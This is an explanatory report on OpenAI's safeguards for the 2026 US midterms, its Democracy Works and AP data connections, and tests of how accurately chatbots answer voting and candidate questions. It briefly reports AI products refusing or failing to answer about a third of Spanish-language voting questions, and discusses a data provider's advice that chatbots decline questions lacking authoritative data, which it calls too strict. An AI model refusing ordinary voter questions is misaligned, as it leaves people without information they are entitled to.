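# OpenAI's election safeguards for the 2026 US midterms and other 2026 elections

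## What OpenAI announced and when each part took effect

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) is a plan that the company, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published on 27 May 2026 for that year's elections. It covers elections around the world, but most of it concerns the United States, which held its midterm elections on 3 November. OpenAI set out five aims and endorsed two bills in the US Senate:

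- give people reliable information about voting and results
- support those who defend election systems against cyberattacks
- make it easier to tell when content comes from AI
- combat misuse of OpenAI's tools
- monitor its models for bias, to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral
- back the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, on deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, on voluntary AI guidelines for election offices

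Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* was the first report of the plan, much of which was already public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* noted that the plan combined pieces of other announcements, such as the watermark for AI-generated images that OpenAI had announced a week earlier. OpenAI's test for political bias dated from the autumn of 2025, and the company presented the whole plan as a continuation of its work on the 2024 elections. CyberScoop highlighted one new element, an agreement with the Associated Press to show live vote counts in ChatGPT.

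That agreement was also one of only two parts of the announcement with a future start date. OpenAI promised vote counts in the US and Brazil in the autumn. It also promised that American users who asked about registration or polling places would see information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with state and local officials to compile voting rules. Nearly everything else was a policy already in force, a tool already available or an open-ended commitment, so it is easiest to check whether OpenAI kept these two promises on time.

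### Who runs American elections

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. In 2026 Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) put the party at 54 or more Senate seats the morning after the election and, by an AP estimate, about 255 House seats.

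State and local offices run these elections, rather than a national one. The US Constitution leaves the times, places and manner of congressional elections to the states. Congress can override them and has done so on some matters, such as a common election day, but it has left most of the details to the states. States in turn hand much of the work to counties, or to cities and towns in places such as Michigan and New England. The country has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, meaning state, county, city or town offices that run elections and set or apply local voting rules.

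The correct answer to "How do I register?" depends on where the voter lives. Texans have to register about a month before election day, Minnesotans can register at the polling place on the day itself, and North Dakota has no voter registration. Rules on identification and postal ballots also vary, and a local office may move a polling place between elections.

Each jurisdiction also counts its own ballots and reports the results to its state, and the responsible authorities certify the final result days or weeks later. The Federal Election Commission regulates campaign finance, while the Election Assistance Commission certifies voting equipment and advises election offices. Neither publishes a national tally on election night, so news organisations collect the local figures and decide for themselves when a trailing candidate can no longer catch up.

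Newsrooms do not always call a race at the same time, so for part of election night the answer to "who won the Senate?" depended on which one a person followed. ABC projected Democratic control of both chambers late on 3 November, calling the Senate at 11:32 p.m. Eastern time. The AP reported the same outcome early the next morning, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026), and counting continued after that.

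### How a chatbot comes by an answer

When a voter asks ChatGPT where to vote, it can get its answer in three ways. OpenAI's plan makes most sense as an attempt to move election questions from one of these to another.

A language model can answer from its training data, a huge body of text from which it learns statistical patterns. Training ends before the public can use the model. When a voter asks about a polling place, the model produces whatever answer those patterns make likely. If the county moved the site in September and training ended in the spring, the training data won't include the new address. The model may then give the old one in fluent prose, with no source for the voter to check.

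Web search gets around the date problem. The software sends a query to a search engine, adds passages from the results to the model's input, and has the model write an answer with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The answer can be current, but its quality depends on the pages the search finds. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter piece from the week of OpenAI's announcement, reports that several large news organisations block AI companies' software from their sites, so searches increasingly return pages from sites that remain open, which gives an advantage to anyone willing to flood the web with material written for AI systems to find.

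The remaining way is a connected data source, where the chatbot queries one chosen provider's database for specific items, such as the polling place for an address or the number of ballots reported so far in a race. The provider becomes responsible for keeping the facts current. The chatbot still has to query the database when a question calls for it, send the right location, and report the result accurately.

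Both promises for autumn 2026 belong to this last category. The case for it is very strong on election night, because training data cannot contain a count still under way and a news article may be an hour out of date. Outside those two services, OpenAI offered only to keep refining web search. Anchor Change, whose author sits on the board of Democracy Works, approved of the choice of providers but pointed out that they mainly help with procedure and that candidate information is harder to source.

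### How many people ask chatbots about elections

OpenAI justified the plan by saying that users already ask ChatGPT how to register, what deadlines apply and where to find official results. Axios was more critical, writing that AI companies were only now addressing a problem that social media companies had faced since 2016. Voters may also have been finding basic information harder to get. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 63% of Americans said it was easy to find out how to register, down from 71% in 2024.

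In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February and found that 49% use chatbots. ChatGPT use was 44%, up from 34% a year before. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot daily. The most common purpose is searching for information, at 42% of adults, while only 13% get news this way. Sixty-six percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over.

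Those figures should not be used as a measure of election use, which is far lower, even though they get quoted in discussions of AI and elections. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reported on a separate Pew survey of 5,273 adults, conducted on 12–18 October. It found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, which is roughly 20 million American adults. The survey ended more than two weeks before election day, so it missed anyone who first asked a chatbot about the elections after that.

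Most of the election questions that 8% asked fell outside OpenAI's new data source, Democracy Works. FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of them looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate (people could pick several purposes). Only 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, which Democracy Works data can answer. That is about 3% of all adults, a rough figure because Pew surveyed only 427 election users, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. Voting logistics may still have been the right place to start, since a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting.

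A May poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, is consistent with this. Anchor Change, whose author conducted the poll with the center, reported that 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a voting decision. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* gave a higher figure from the same poll, about one voter in five, but around half of those voters had not used AI this way and only might do so in future.

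Other estimates are higher. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, gives a range of 8% to 40% of adults, depending on how the pollster asks. The upper figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The range is too wide for an average to be useful. Pew asked the narrowest and most relevant question, about these elections and current use, so 8% is the better working figure for deliberate use in mid-October.

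These numbers don't include people who see AI answers without looking for them. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Anchor Change cites a Caucus AI poll in which 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that only 21% of voters under 35 and 8% of those over 65 said they would turn to chatbots. The public therefore gets much of its AI election information through Google's products, where OpenAI's promises don't apply.

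### From the May plan to election day

The main dates are these:

- 27 May: OpenAI published the plan.
- 5 October: Midterm voting was already under way, as reported in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).
- 20 October: OpenAI added an update to the plan, two weeks before election day.
- 28 October: Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*, reported on what OpenAI calls its Election Operations Center. It was to stay active until all votes were counted, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026).
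- 3 November: Election day.

The October update covered some parts of the plan and passed over others.

| Part of the plan | What OpenAI wrote on 27 May | What OpenAI wrote on 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Voting information from Democracy Works | Coming to ChatGPT in the US | Live in the US, across languages |
| AP vote counts | Starting in the autumn, US and Brazil | Available for both countries once polls close |
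| Images of election interference, or that may discourage voting | A ban on using its tools for interference or to keep people from voting | The same ban, plus cartoon-like pictures in place of realistic ones (new) |
| Security tools | On offer to registered voting system manufacturers; briefings for state officials' associations | Free access for manufacturers and for state election authorities (new) |
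| Marks on AI-generated images | A watermark, signed metadata and a preview of a checking tool | Nothing further |
| Political advertising and mass-produced campaign messages | Not allowed | Still not allowed |
| Political neutrality, reports on misuse, the two bills | Commitments and endorsements | Nothing further |

OpenAI nominally kept both of its autumn promises, but it is harder to judge how useful the timing was. On 20 October the company wrote that the Democracy Works connection was "now live", without giving a launch date. If it went live around then, registration had already closed in Texas, Ohio and other states with a deadline about a month before the election. Voters there could still use it to find a polling place, but not to register in time. OpenAI also did not specify whether the AP vote counts were in ChatGPT by the night of 4 October, when Brazil held the first round of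 its general election. In the US, nobody needed the counts until the evening of 3 November.

In October, OpenAI added what it calls stylization. A user who asks for a realistic picture of, say, election interference gets a cartoon-like illustration, regardless of intent. The May plan did not include this, and until October OpenAI had described its election rules for images in terms of what users may not do.

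The security offer also changed between May and October. In May, OpenAI said it had offered its security tools to voting-system manufacturers and was arranging for state authorities to hear about them through their two national associations. Early coverage described a broader offer. Axios reported that OpenAI was already offering the products to state officials in May, and CyberScoop wrote that election officials could get them. OpenAI first mentioned free access for state authorities themselves in its October update. It did not give a date for that offer either, and a state office that received it in mid-October would have had little time to find and fix a weakness before voting ended.

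## How ChatGPT gets voting information from Democracy Works

The authoritative source for a piece of voting information is the office legally responsible for it, which is usually the state's election office for a registration deadline and a county or town clerk for a polling place address. If ChatGPT and the clerk's site give different addresses, the voter should use the clerk's. OpenAI accepted this in its October update, writing that election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results".

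Democracy Works, a nonprofit with no such legal role, collects what election offices publish, checks it, puts it into a standard format and charges technology companies for access. In *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026), Democracy Works calls state and local officials the "source of truth" for its data. Each election jurisdiction publishes its rules in its own way, and few could build a separate connection to every AI company. A single database solves that problem, but it adds a step between the office and the voter where mistakes can enter.

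### How Democracy Works compiles the data

Democracy Works explains in *Our Research* that before each calendar year, its researchers list the known election dates in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. They leave the detailed guidance until closer to each election because new laws, lawsuits and candidate filings can change it. They get most of the rules from state and local election websites, and email or phone officials about the rest. They also read local councils' notices and minutes, and track bills in every state with LegiScan, a legislation database.

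Most of Democracy Works' data comes from election jurisdictions, but its researchers sometimes work out a deadline from their own reading of state law or local code while they wait for officials to confirm it. Luis Lozada, the organisation's chief executive, said the data comes from "the jurisdiction itself" in *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), an interview published by States United, a nonprofit that supports state officials. His description does not fit the calculated deadlines until an official confirms them. Information about candidates and ballot measures comes from Ballotpedia, another nonprofit.

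The researchers then compare official sources and check dates, deadlines and rules twice. State election offices help review entries for state-level and higher elections. People also write the guidance that voters read. In *Transforming Election Data into Actionable Voting Guidance*, Democracy Works rules out generative AI for both research and writing. The guidance uses each state's own terms, so voters in a state that uses "absentee ballot" will see that instead of "mail ballot".

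The database gets its polling places from the Voting Information Project, through which Democracy Works collects locations from state and local election administrators. According to Democracy Works' *Elections API*, the project published more than 300,000 polling places, early-voting sites and ballot drop boxes in 2024. It covered every state and Washington, D.C., for the 2026 general election, but Democracy Works' *Where to Vote* says that coverage of primaries and local elections depends on which offices take part and when they publish.

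All this suggests careful work, though the account comes from Democracy Works, which sells the data. It describes its checks in detail but gives no error rate for the finished database.

### What the Elections API returns and what it leaves out

An API is a way for one program to request data from another. A company's software sends Democracy Works' API a state code or a street address. The system locates the address on a map, identifies the political districts that contain it, and returns the elections and election offices that apply there. Every district has a standard code, so the system can distinguish a county election from a city or school board election at the same address.

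Democracy Works provides the data in two kinds of record, according to its developer documentation. An election record has the dates and deadlines for one election, with guidance on how to vote in it. An authority record has the state's standing rules on registration and identification. The API can also supply contact details for more than 8,500 local election offices. The data is detailed enough to show whether a postal ballot must be posted or received by the deadline, which can determine whether the vote counts.

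The database has several gaps:

- **Small places.** It generally covers elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people (or 5,000 voters, as Democracy Works puts it on its research page). People in a village of 800 can still get information on the midterms, since those are statewide elections, but their village council election may be missing.
- **The voter's own record.** The API cannot tell anyone whether they are registered. It supplies a link to the state's lookup tool.
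- **Most languages.** The guidance exists in English and Spanish. OpenAI describes the ChatGPT service as live "across languages", so for a question in Vietnamese, ChatGPT presumably has to translate text that people wrote and checked in English.

The API also offers candidate information from Ballotpedia, but OpenAI promised only information about voting procedure and did not say that ChatGPT would use the candidate data.

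### Answering directly or sending the voter elsewhere

Democracy Works' July article describes three ways companies use the data. Some answer the voter's question directly. Others send the voter to a page such as TurboVote, Democracy Works' website for voters. A third group does both, giving dates and deadlines in the product and linking to a trusted page for the next steps.

TurboVote helps people register to vote or request a postal ballot, shows them a sample ballot, and sends reminders by text message and email, according to Democracy Works' *Deliver Accurate Election Data at Scale*. Since June 2026 it has also shown voting locations without sending voters to another site, according to the organization's *Making it Easier to Find Where to Vote in TurboVote* (2026). Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, directs users of its chatbot Claude to TurboVote.

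OpenAI chose direct answers, and its October update describes bringing the information "directly into ChatGPT", with links to official election sources so that people can check it. Democracy Works makes a good case for this approach, arguing that people rarely click on source links after reading an AI summary, so each extra click loses voters. But a voter who doesn't click never sees the page that a person wrote and checked, and has to rely on ChatGPT having passed on the information correctly. A chatbot can give a date in one line with little risk, while registration instructions have conditions and exceptions that are easy to lose, so the mixed approach looks safest for anything complicated.

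### Which questions to answer, refer or decline

Democracy Works also publishes a 40-page manual for AI developers. The manual lists questions voters are likely to ask and sorts them by whether a chatbot should answer from the API, refer the user elsewhere or decline, according to *A New Resource for AI Developers*. Democracy Works released an updated manual in 2026, but the examples below come from *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools*, a public summary of the earlier version.

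The data is suitable for answering questions about election dates, registration deadlines and ways of voting. The chatbot should first ask for at least the user's state.

Referring users to another site is useful when a question has more exceptions than a chatbot can list. For example, some chatbots have said only that the voting age is 18, but some states let 17-year-olds vote in certain elections. The manual advises chatbots to mention that exceptions exist and link to the state's election site. If a chatbot is not connected to the API, Democracy Works recommends sending every voting question to TurboVote.

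A chatbot should decline requests that are plainly malicious or discriminatory. Declining questions for which no authoritative data exists, as the same advice recommends, seems too strict. If a village election is missing from the database, the chatbot would help more by giving the user the phone number of the local election office, which the API may well have.

Democracy Works also says developers should not store responses for long, because the information goes out of date. They should not let AI paraphrase or summarise the data, in case it introduces a mistake. Democracy Works also advises against showing raw data without context, unless the data answers the question by itself. The chatbot is meant to take the facts from the API and write the surrounding text.

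This rule is hard for a chatbot to follow because it normally answers by composing new sentences. A developer could comply by displaying the address or deadline in a box that the model cannot edit. OpenAI did not specify in its May plan or October update whether ChatGPT uses such a box or has the model rewrite the information.

### A voter who has moved to another county

Suppose a registered voter moves from Madison, Wisconsin, to Milwaukee on 12 October 2026 and asks ChatGPT two weeks later where to vote. Wisconsin requires people to have lived at an address for 28 days before they can vote from it, and those who moved within the state more recently vote from their old address. This voter moved 22 days before the election, so the right answer is the old polling place in Madison. If the voter had moved in early September, the right answer would have been the polling place for the new address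 in Milwaukee, where the voter could have registered on election day.

ChatGPT has to get through six steps to reach that answer, and it can fail at any of them.

1. **Using the data.** The software has to recognise a voting question and query the API. If the model answers from its training data or an ordinary web search, the partnership with Democracy Works makes no difference.
2. **Getting the address.** Without one, the API can supply statewide rules but no polling place. With the new address alone, it would return a polling place in Milwaukee, which is real, open on election day and wrong for this voter. ChatGPT needs both addresses and the date of the move.
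3. **Finding the rule.** In the sample Wisconsin record in Democracy Works' documentation, the advice for people who have moved is to register again at the new address. The 28-day requirement appears under a different question, about who can register. The sample is only an illustration and the live record may be clearer, but a chatbot that used the first answer alone would mislead this voter.
4. **Choosing the election.** By default the API returns all the elections for an address, including past ones. Developers can set a start date to exclude those. If they forget, ChatGPT could give details from an earlier primary.
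5. **Checking for late changes.** A clerk may have to move a polling place because of a flood or a power cut. Democracy Works (2026), in its announcement of the partnership, promised to pass on emergency changes quickly, but it gave no target time. Companies can also download the data in bulk, and a downloaded copy misses any change made since.
6. **Wording the answer.** The API covers early-voting sites, drop-off points and election-day polling places. If the model blurs them together, the voter may arrive on 3 November at an early-voting site that has already closed.

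The second step is probably the most dangerous because the voter would have no reason to doubt the answer, which would give a current address with an official link beside it. Asking "When did you move?" would prevent the mistake. The manual's advice to ask for the user's state is not enough here, since both addresses are in Wisconsin.

### Perplexity's election hub in 2024

Most of those mistakes can happen even when every record in the database is correct. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, opened an election information hub before the US elections of November 2024, and the hub gave some inaccurate answers even though its suppliers were accurate. It had the same two partners that OpenAI chose for 2026. The Associated Press supplied election news, and Democracy Works supplied data on elections and polling places.

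Users of Perplexity's election hub could enter a postal code to get AI-written summaries of the races and measures on their ballot, drawn from sources such as Ballotpedia, and could ask a chatbot follow-up questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Voter's Helper* (2024) reports that tests by the news site The Verge found errors in some of the summaries, which did not consistently mention that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had withdrawn from the presidential race. The hub also made mistakes in candidate profiles and mishandled write-in candidates, whose names voters add to the ballot by hand. Perplexity later fixed many of the errors.

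The reported mistakes were all about candidates, and *Voter's Helper* mentions none in polling places or deadlines, so they are weak evidence against Democracy Works' voting information. They are better evidence about what happens after the data arrives, though they don't show whether the sources were out of date or Perplexity's model left out facts they contained. Kennedy's withdrawal had been national news since August, so good information was easy to find.

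OpenAI avoids part of this problem by making a narrower promise. Software can copy a polling place from a record, while a model has to select and condense information to write a candidate profile. But most people in Pew's October survey who used AI for election information asked about candidates, and ChatGPT may still answer those questions with the kind of AI-written summary that went wrong in Perplexity's hub.

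### When the service became available

The connection most likely launched in the first three weeks of October. OpenAI confirmed on 20 October that it was running. On 30 September, States United wrote that the Elections API "will supply" data to the largest AI platforms during the midterms. The future tense suggests the work was unfinished then, but this is weak evidence because States United didn't name OpenAI in that sentence.

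How much that timing mattered depends on the state. The dates below follow from each state's election rules.

| State | Last day to register for 3 November | First day of early voting in person |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Election day, at the polling place | 18 September |
| Ohio | 5 October | 6 October |
| Texas | 5 October | 19 October |
| Pennsylvania | 19 October | No early voting at polling places |
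| New York | 24 October | 24 October |

The service started on 20 October, one day after Pennsylvania's voter registration deadline and after the earlier deadlines in Texas and Ohio. New Yorkers had four days left to register. Minnesotans could also still register, although voting there had begun a month earlier.

The timing was much better for polling places, which most people look up late. TurboVote's figures fit that pattern. In the last days before the election, Democracy Works reported that 59% of "engaged subscribers" had looked up where to vote. These subscribers signed up for voting reminders, so they are probably more organised than the average ChatGPT user.

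OpenAI could have launched the service in two stages, adding registration deadlines in early September and polling places in October. The service would then have reached voters in all five states while they could still register. Polling places often change as an election approaches, which is a reason to add them late, but state law usually fixes registration deadlines months ahead, and Democracy Works already had them in its database.

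## How accurate chatbots' answers to voters are

About one in ten ChatGPT answers was wrong, outdated or incomplete in the two most recent tests of questions about how to vote. Earlier in 2026, ChatGPT did much worse on questions about who was running for office. Most of the evidence dates from before OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works' data, so it gives a fair picture of the problem OpenAI wanted to fix but isn't enough to determine whether the fix worked.

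### What counts as a good answer

Researchers judge election answers by four standards, and headline figures often mix them:

- An accurate answer contains no false statement.
- A complete answer includes everything the voter needs in order to act on it, such as a deadline or an exception.
- A current answer follows the rules for this election instead of an earlier one.
- An answer that points to the official source names or links to the office responsible for the information, usually through the state's election website.

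A chatbot's answer can easily be accurate but incomplete. Utah, for example, requires people who vote by post to write four digits from an identification number on their ballot paperwork. An answer that mentions only this rule is accurate, but it leaves out that in 2026 Utah still counted a ballot without the digits if officials could verify the signature. A voter who has posted the ballot and forgotten the digits needs to know that. In the interview with States United, Luis Lozada of Democracy Works called accuracy and usefulness "two different bars".

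It makes sense to count outdated answers separately from other inaccurate answers because they have a different remedy. Newer data can correct an old deadline, but it won't help much if a model misinterprets a rule it has been given.

### Questions about how to vote

ChatGPT's best result comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which reports two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In October 2025 the researchers collected 281 ChatGPT answers in six states to three questions: how to register, when the primary is and when the general election is. Of these, 23 (8.2%) contained factual errors. In January and February 2026 they asked a wider set of questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, using the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, and found no errors.

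An error rate of zero is a good result, but the drop from 8.2% doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved, because both the questions and the states changed. The sample was also fairly small, at about 160 ChatGPT answers in early 2026, judging by the published percentages. Even if the true error rate were nearly 2%, a sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in 20.

ChatGPT pointed people to the official source much less consistently, mentioning a state election site in only 39.4% of its answers. The rate was 88.2% when the researchers asked for the nearest polling place and 33.6% for all other questions. States United attributes the difference to ChatGPT not having an address, so it had to send people to the state's lookup tool. With the Democracy Works connection, ChatGPT can now find the polling place itself, so whether voters still see the official link depends on how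 OpenAI designs the answer.

States United treats whether a chatbot refers voters to the state's site as the most important measure of usefulness, which seems too strong for simple questions. Someone who asks for the date of the general election and gets the right answer doesn't need a link, but someone who asks how to register usually does, because they have to register on the state's site or find its form there.

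*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, published on 3 September, is the most detailed test of voting questions. In mid-June, the researchers put 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about election controversies to six models in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, producing 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, they first wrote full correct answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible problems, and seven analysts scored the models' answers by hand.

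OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with web search on, did best, giving accurate and complete answers 89.3% of the time in English (134 of 150) and 82% in Spanish (123 of 150). Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84% in English, and the other four models scored between 61% and 66%.

Across all six models, 16% of the English answers were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues estimate that 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter, a figure that counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers. That is probably too low, because they marked an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but someone following it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

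Recent changes in the law caused some of the worst mistakes. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match the official record can confirm it after election day, which officials call curing the ballot. The deadline used to be five business days after the election, but a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for the 2026 elections. Five of the six models, including GPT-5.5, gave the old deadline in at least one language. For the election on 3 November, the deadline was Sunday 8 November instead of Tuesday 10 November, so a voter who relied on the old rule and went in on Monday would have been too late.

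GPT-5.5 scored lowest in Arizona, where no model exceeded 70%. The researchers suggest that all the models had trouble finding up-to-date information there. Scores in Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests differences between the models themselves. A connected database should help more when information is hard to find, as in Arizona, than when the models differ, as in Ohio.

The hardest question about Ohio was whether someone who had missed the deadline to change their address could still vote. The six models gave 12 answers, seven of which were outdated or wrong, often about which polling place the person should use. The Wisconsin voter who moved to Milwaukee would run into the same problem.

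The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked directly about Utah's four digits, 10 of 12 answers explained that officials could use the signature instead. When they asked three other questions about voting by post in Utah, only nine of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained that the signature could be used. This is a serious weakness, because people who have never heard of a rule can't ask about it.

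Answers without any citations were especially poor. Only a third of them were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched for outside information.

The leading questions gave more encouraging results. The six models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and GPT-5.5 directed users to a reliable source more than 90% of the time. Every model except xAI's Grok failed to reject a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Counting this as a failure may be harsh, because the state had a real case of illegal ballot collection in 2018.

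ChatGPT did less well than it first appears in the test closest to election day. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI products, including ChatGPT. Innovating for the Public Good, a research group founded by Page Gardner, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to collect the answers. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was closer to what people type.

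The accuracy figures come from an October sample, so the 152,000 total doesn't indicate their precision. In that sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. ChatGPT's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in ten, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Anthropic's Claude.

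GPT-5.5's failure rate in June was also close to one in ten in English, but that figure includes incomplete answers, while the October figure includes only wrong or outdated ones. If both groups had counted the same way, ChatGPT's failure rate would probably have been higher in October than in June. This isn't good evidence that ChatGPT got worse, because the October questions may have been harder.

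Chatbots had a poor record before the 2024 elections too. In January 2024, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University to rate answers from five models, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), one in five answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 was inaccurate, the lowest rate of the five. The raters judged 39% of all answers incomplete. These results can't be compared directly with those from 2026 because the questions and scoring were different.

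### The gap between English and Spanish

All six models in the June test did worse in Spanish than in English, with the share of accurate and complete answers falling from 71% to 55%. GPT-5.5 had the smallest drop, about seven percentage points, or 11 of 150 answers. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size about 7% of the time, so the GPT-5.5 result is only suggestive on its own. A real gap is much more likely given that every other model also did worse.

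De la Fuente and colleagues found that Spanish answers were about as long as English ones, or longer, but more often left out a deadline, an exception or a way to register. Missing information accounted for about 64% of the overall decline. When asked whether a person could vote by mail in their state, chatbots gave complete and accurate answers 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points below the English rate. Literal translation also led some answers to confuse voting locations with county election offices, which could send a voter to the wrong building.

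Innovating for the Public Good also tested four voting questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. With Gardner, it reports that 32% of the Spanish answers were a refusal, an error message or no answer at all, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish, which makes them less useful to voters who can't read English. These figures cover all the products together, so ChatGPT may have done better or worse.

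The Democracy Works connection could help most with answers in Spanish, provided ChatGPT uses the checked Spanish guidance instead of translating the English record. A translation could again lose the conditions and exceptions.

### Questions about candidates and districts

States United found that in early 2026, ChatGPT's lists of candidates left someone out 88.9% of the time for governor, 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. States United still counted these answers as accurate because the people ChatGPT named were real candidates.

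The 88.9% figure corresponds to eight lists out of nine, or 16 out of 18, so the sample was tiny. The test also took place in January and February, when candidates were still filing to run. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor, and every written list from ChatGPT or Google for that race was incomplete. The rate was 44.4% in Pennsylvania. Candidate lists are much shorter after the primaries and no longer change every week, so the result is a poor guide to what voters saw in October.

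States United calls the problem structural because models learn from old data and search the web only periodically. But a live connection to official candidate filings, which States United recommends, would fix most of it. ChatGPT instead relied heavily on Wikipedia, linking to it an average of 5.6 times in each answer about a governor's race. OpenAI has promised to use data from Democracy Works, but that promise doesn't cover information about candidates.

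Voter guides are harder still, because the chatbot first has to work out which races are on a person's ballot. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides, reviewed 3,000 of them and published its findings on 24 October. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) spread the findings further in early November. A guide that ChatGPT wrote for a Missouri resident included a Senate seat that wasn't up for election.

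The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, which that article's subheading misreports as an error rate of nearly 48%. When they did give a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Out of 100 guides, then, about 48 had no district, 11 had the wrong one and 41 had the right one. A wrong district is more dangerous than a missing one, because the voter may read about candidates who aren't on their ballot. The percentages cover all the chatbots together, so they don't show ChatGPT's own rate.

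Democracy Works' service already matches addresses to districts. ChatGPT could avoid many of these mistakes by querying it before writing a voter guide, but OpenAI hasn't promised that ChatGPT will do this.

False information on the web is harder to deal with. According to Wilkins, the errors in the guides usually came from other AI-generated websites. In a different case, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted on 20 October to fabricating its survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reported that the firm's numbers had already reached AI answers about 15 races. The New York Times and other organisations that compile polls had picked up the figures too, so even a chatbot that used only well-known sources could have repeated them.

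### Why the headline figures differ so much

*Introducing NewsBench*, an evaluation of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok released in May by the company Forum AI, found that 90% of the chatbots' answers about elections were flawed. Experts judged 12,542 answers to 3,136 questions on politics and other news. An election answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a news outlet controlled by a foreign state.

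A much smaller share of the answers, nearly 36%, got a fact wrong, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). More than half of all the election answers therefore failed only because of bias or sources. The 36% error rate is high, but it doesn't support the claim by Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, that the tools got fact-checking wrong "nearly every time". The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the chatbots often gave biased or inaccurate answers with misleading confidence. Both of Forum AI's percentages combine the four chatbots.

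Here are the main figures side by side, with what each one counts:

| Test | When | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT answers with a factual error | 0% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT lists for governor that omitted a candidate | 88.9% |
| Forum AI | Published in May 2026 | Four chatbots' election answers with an error, a partisan lean or a foreign state-controlled source | 90% |
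| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 answers in English that were wrong, outdated or incomplete | 10.7% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | ChatGPT voting answers that were wrong or outdated | About 10% |
| Washington Post, in Wilkins | Published on 24 October 2026 | Chatbots' attempts that found no congressional district | 48% |

The type of question explains a lot of the spread. "When is the general election?" has one short answer that appears on thousands of websites, while a question about the latest political news may have no settled answer yet. The wording also matters. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots, many of which scored above 90% on multiple-choice news questions but did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. Voters often ask such questions, for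 example "Which form do I need to register on election day?" in a state that doesn't allow election-day registration.

Scoring rules can matter just as much. If a chatbot correctly explains how to register in Michigan but omits a deadline and a link to the state's site, the answer passes States United's accuracy measure, but De la Fuente and colleagues could mark it as incomplete.

The June test probably produced lower scores than a random sample of states would have, because De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for their recent rule changes, lawsuits and election controversies. They warn against treating the results as a national average. The lower scores may still be more relevant to voters in Arizona or Ohio.

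It also matters whether researchers test the product voters use. States United used the ChatGPT website. De la Fuente and colleagues reached GPT-5.5 through a developer API, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 averaged about three citations per answer to the ordinary voter questions, 95% of them to government sources, while ChatGPT averaged about ten links in the States United test and often used Wikipedia. The questions and dates also differed, so the method of access may explain only part of the difference.

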